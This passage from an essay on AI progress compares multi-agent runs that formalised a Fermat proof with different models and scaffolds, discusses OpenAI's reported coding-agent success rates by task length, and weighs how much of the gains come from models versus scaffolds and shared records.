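### The same proof without the platform

In November 2026 Anthropic tried the proof again with an early version of a newer model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that worked without access to Prove2Me or direction from a researcher. They finished in 28.7 hours, produced a third as much output, and wrote a proof a seventh as long. The table gives output in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time.

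| | Early arrangement | Prove2Me | General tools and a shared database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research model comparable to Fable 5.1 | Failed | 11 days, about 6 billion tokens | |
| Early version of Fable 5.2 | | | 28.7 hours, about 2 billion tokens |

Both the model and the scaffold changed between the two successful runs, so the table does not show whether the better model made the specialised scaffold unnecessary. Separating their effects would require the results missing from the table. For instance, if the older model had also succeeded with general tools, less of the improvement would be due to the new model.

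The second team also started with more help. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove (the theorem itself and 59 milestones toward it), along with the necessary definitions and a one-sentence sketch of the proof. It also supplied 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the first team had already proved. These were a tiny fraction of the first team's theorems, though they may have been among the harder ones. With the list, the second team could skip some of the planning that the first team had to do for itself.

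A later group inherited a plan and some completed parts from an earlier one, and finished about nine times as fast. The number of agents also increased, so we can't tell how much of that speed came from the inheritance. The result can be seen as a confounded experiment or as an example of what culture does.

The second team still had shared memory. Each agent had its own workspace and could submit files to a common collection. The agents also shared a database, which they used to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. This setup did many of the jobs that Prove2Me had done. So the newer agents didn't need a platform designed for mathematics, but there is no evidence that they could work without a common record.

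Scaffolds can also go out of date in smaller ways. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model behaves differently from earlier ones in several respects, and it separately covers instructions written for earlier models. Testing a new model with old instructions may therefore underestimate it. The fairest comparison would test both models with the same scaffold, and also test each with the scaffold that suits it best.

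### What a single agent could have done

Neither run included a comparison with one agent given the same total budget. In question-answering experiments, teams have often lost most of their advantage when compared this way. The usual form of this control, a vote among independent answers, would not work here. Two billion tokens divided among 1,000 agents is two million each, and the finished proof was nearly two million lines long. An agent working alone would have run out of tokens before writing out a proof of that length, even if it knew every step in advance.

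The real alternative to the team is a single agent, which at 100 tokens a second would need almost eight months to produce two billion tokens and almost two years to produce the six billion of the first run. The team was therefore certain to be faster, but it is unknown whether it was more efficient. A single agent would not duplicate work or wait for replies, so it might have needed fewer tokens in total.

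No model can hold billions of tokens in its context, so a single agent would also have to write notes to read later, and it could lose track of the project as the early teams did. A useful comparison would therefore give one agent and many agents the same kind of record. If one agent with Prove2Me needed about as many tokens as the team, the gain would come from the record, and the extra agents would mainly save time.

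Cost is not much of an obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so two billion would cost $80,000, not counting the text the agents read. A smaller theorem would also work. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days, which one agent could repeat in a reasonable time.

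The Fermat runs show that teams of agents can build very long chains of checked results. But a finished proof doesn't show how much of the achievement came from the number of agents, how much from the shared record, and how much from models that had become good at mathematics.

### OpenAI's research tasks

Formal proofs are unusually easy to check and divide. For messier work, OpenAI estimates how often its researchers' coding agents complete their tasks, and it groups the tasks by how long a person would take. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's November report. On tasks of two to four hours, the estimated rate of success without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

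The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, which would be about 3.3 percentage points a month if the rise was even. Measurements from two dates can't distinguish an even rise from no change until September followed by a doubling within a few weeks. OpenAI's previous report, *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. This is evidence against a single late jump, although OpenAI changed its method before the November report, so the two sets of results aren't exactly comparable.

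OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and the share of monitoring rose from 20% to 60%, overall success would rise from about 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents. Researchers could produce such a rise through cultural learning among people, by learning from colleagues which jobs agents do well and delegating more of them.

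The figures could also understate the improvement, because researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work within the same time band. In its September report, OpenAI found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before.

Neither report divides the improvement between models and scaffolds. To do so, OpenAI would have to run March's model in October's scaffold, and October's model in March's scaffold, on the same tasks. The table shows three results it might get, with invented numbers for the two missing measurements.

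| March's model, October's scaffold | October's model, March's scaffold | Separate gains, out of a total of 23 points | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 2 from the scaffold, 21 from the model | The model did most of it |
| 42% | 27% | 19 from the scaffold, 4 from the model | The scaffold did most of it |
| 25% | 28% | 2 from the scaffold, 5 from the model, 16 only from both | The scaffold pays only with a good enough model |

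The first result would favour the raw-cognition case, or the case in which models absorbed the culture that matters during training. The second would suggest that the older model had unused potential. The third would suggest a threshold, and there would be little point in dividing the credit, since most of the gain would need both changes. The second result would still be ambiguous, because a scaffold can improve by adding a better code editor as well as by giving agents access to what others have learned.

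Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and by October that had risen to $2,400. This fourfold rise in about two months measures how much people used the agents, not what the agents could do. OpenAI gives several possible reasons for it, including more activity, more expensive models, and changes to how the models and their scaffolds behave.

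Agents may be taking over part of a lab's informal exchange of knowledge. OpenAI reports that they are good at troubleshooting its internal research systems. Attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for such problems, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell. Agents can't learn about one company's internal systems from the public internet, so they must be learning from training on internal material or from what they read or discover as they work. OpenAI does not distinguish between these sources.

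People still guide much of the work. In the six months before the September report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A model that does well with an expert's occasional correction is also benefiting from the expert's knowledge, and counting only unassisted successes leaves out that benefit.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the November data to argue that progress is slower than many forecasts imply. Forecasters often track an AI system's task horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes at a given success rate. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one. He adds that the internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict.

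The success rates support him at least about the level. Agents that manage 46% of tasks of two to four hours presumably reach 80% only on tasks much shorter than two hours. The difference may arise because benchmark tasks come with everything an agent needs to know, while real tasks depend on habits and past decisions that colleagues know but haven't written down. If so, a better model would close only part of the gap, and a good shared record might close more of it. The available figures don't test this guess.

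### Jumps with and without a new model

Most of the abrupt improvements on record arrived with a new model. *“全球最强模型”又刷新了，但这还是给人用的吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a later version of FrontierCode, which measures whether open-source maintainers would accept a model's code. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 32.4%. A gain of almost 17 points between neighbouring versions is large, but we would need a longer series of scores to tell whether it was off the trend.

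The evaluation group METR has plotted one longer series, an index of Anthropic's models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum writer dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in several ways and suspected a substantial jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by faster progress. In dprkay's version, the later trend is 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. METR itself rejects the idea that there was only a jump. With so few models on the graph, a jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart.

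Neither would necessarily be a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. At the trend dprkay uses, 29 index points a year, a moderate discontinuity of ten years' progress would require a jump of 290 points. When a field moves this fast, an improvement can astonish its users and still amount to a few months of progress at the usual rate.

Jumps in capability without a new model are harder to find, partly because developers publish scores when they release a model and seldom test it again a year later in a better scaffold. They also tend to change the model and the scaffold at the same time, so the new model's score can include gains from a better scaffold.

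The Fermat project has two possible examples. One is a fairly mundane change in the equipment around the agents, which raised the limit on team size at least tenfold. When the agents shared one computer, more than half of Anthropic's 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because they ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. After Martin and his colleagues gave each agent a separate virtual machine, they could run 1,000 agents.

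The other is the move to Prove2Me, after which an effort that had repeatedly failed proved almost 3,000 theorems a day. Assuming the model stayed the same, this is very close to what Pope's critic meant by suggesting that AI might lack something as small as a good way for agents to organise their notes. Wiles's proof, Mathlib, Lean and a model that could prove individual statements were already available. Together they formed an overhang, which a format for dividing the work released within two weeks.
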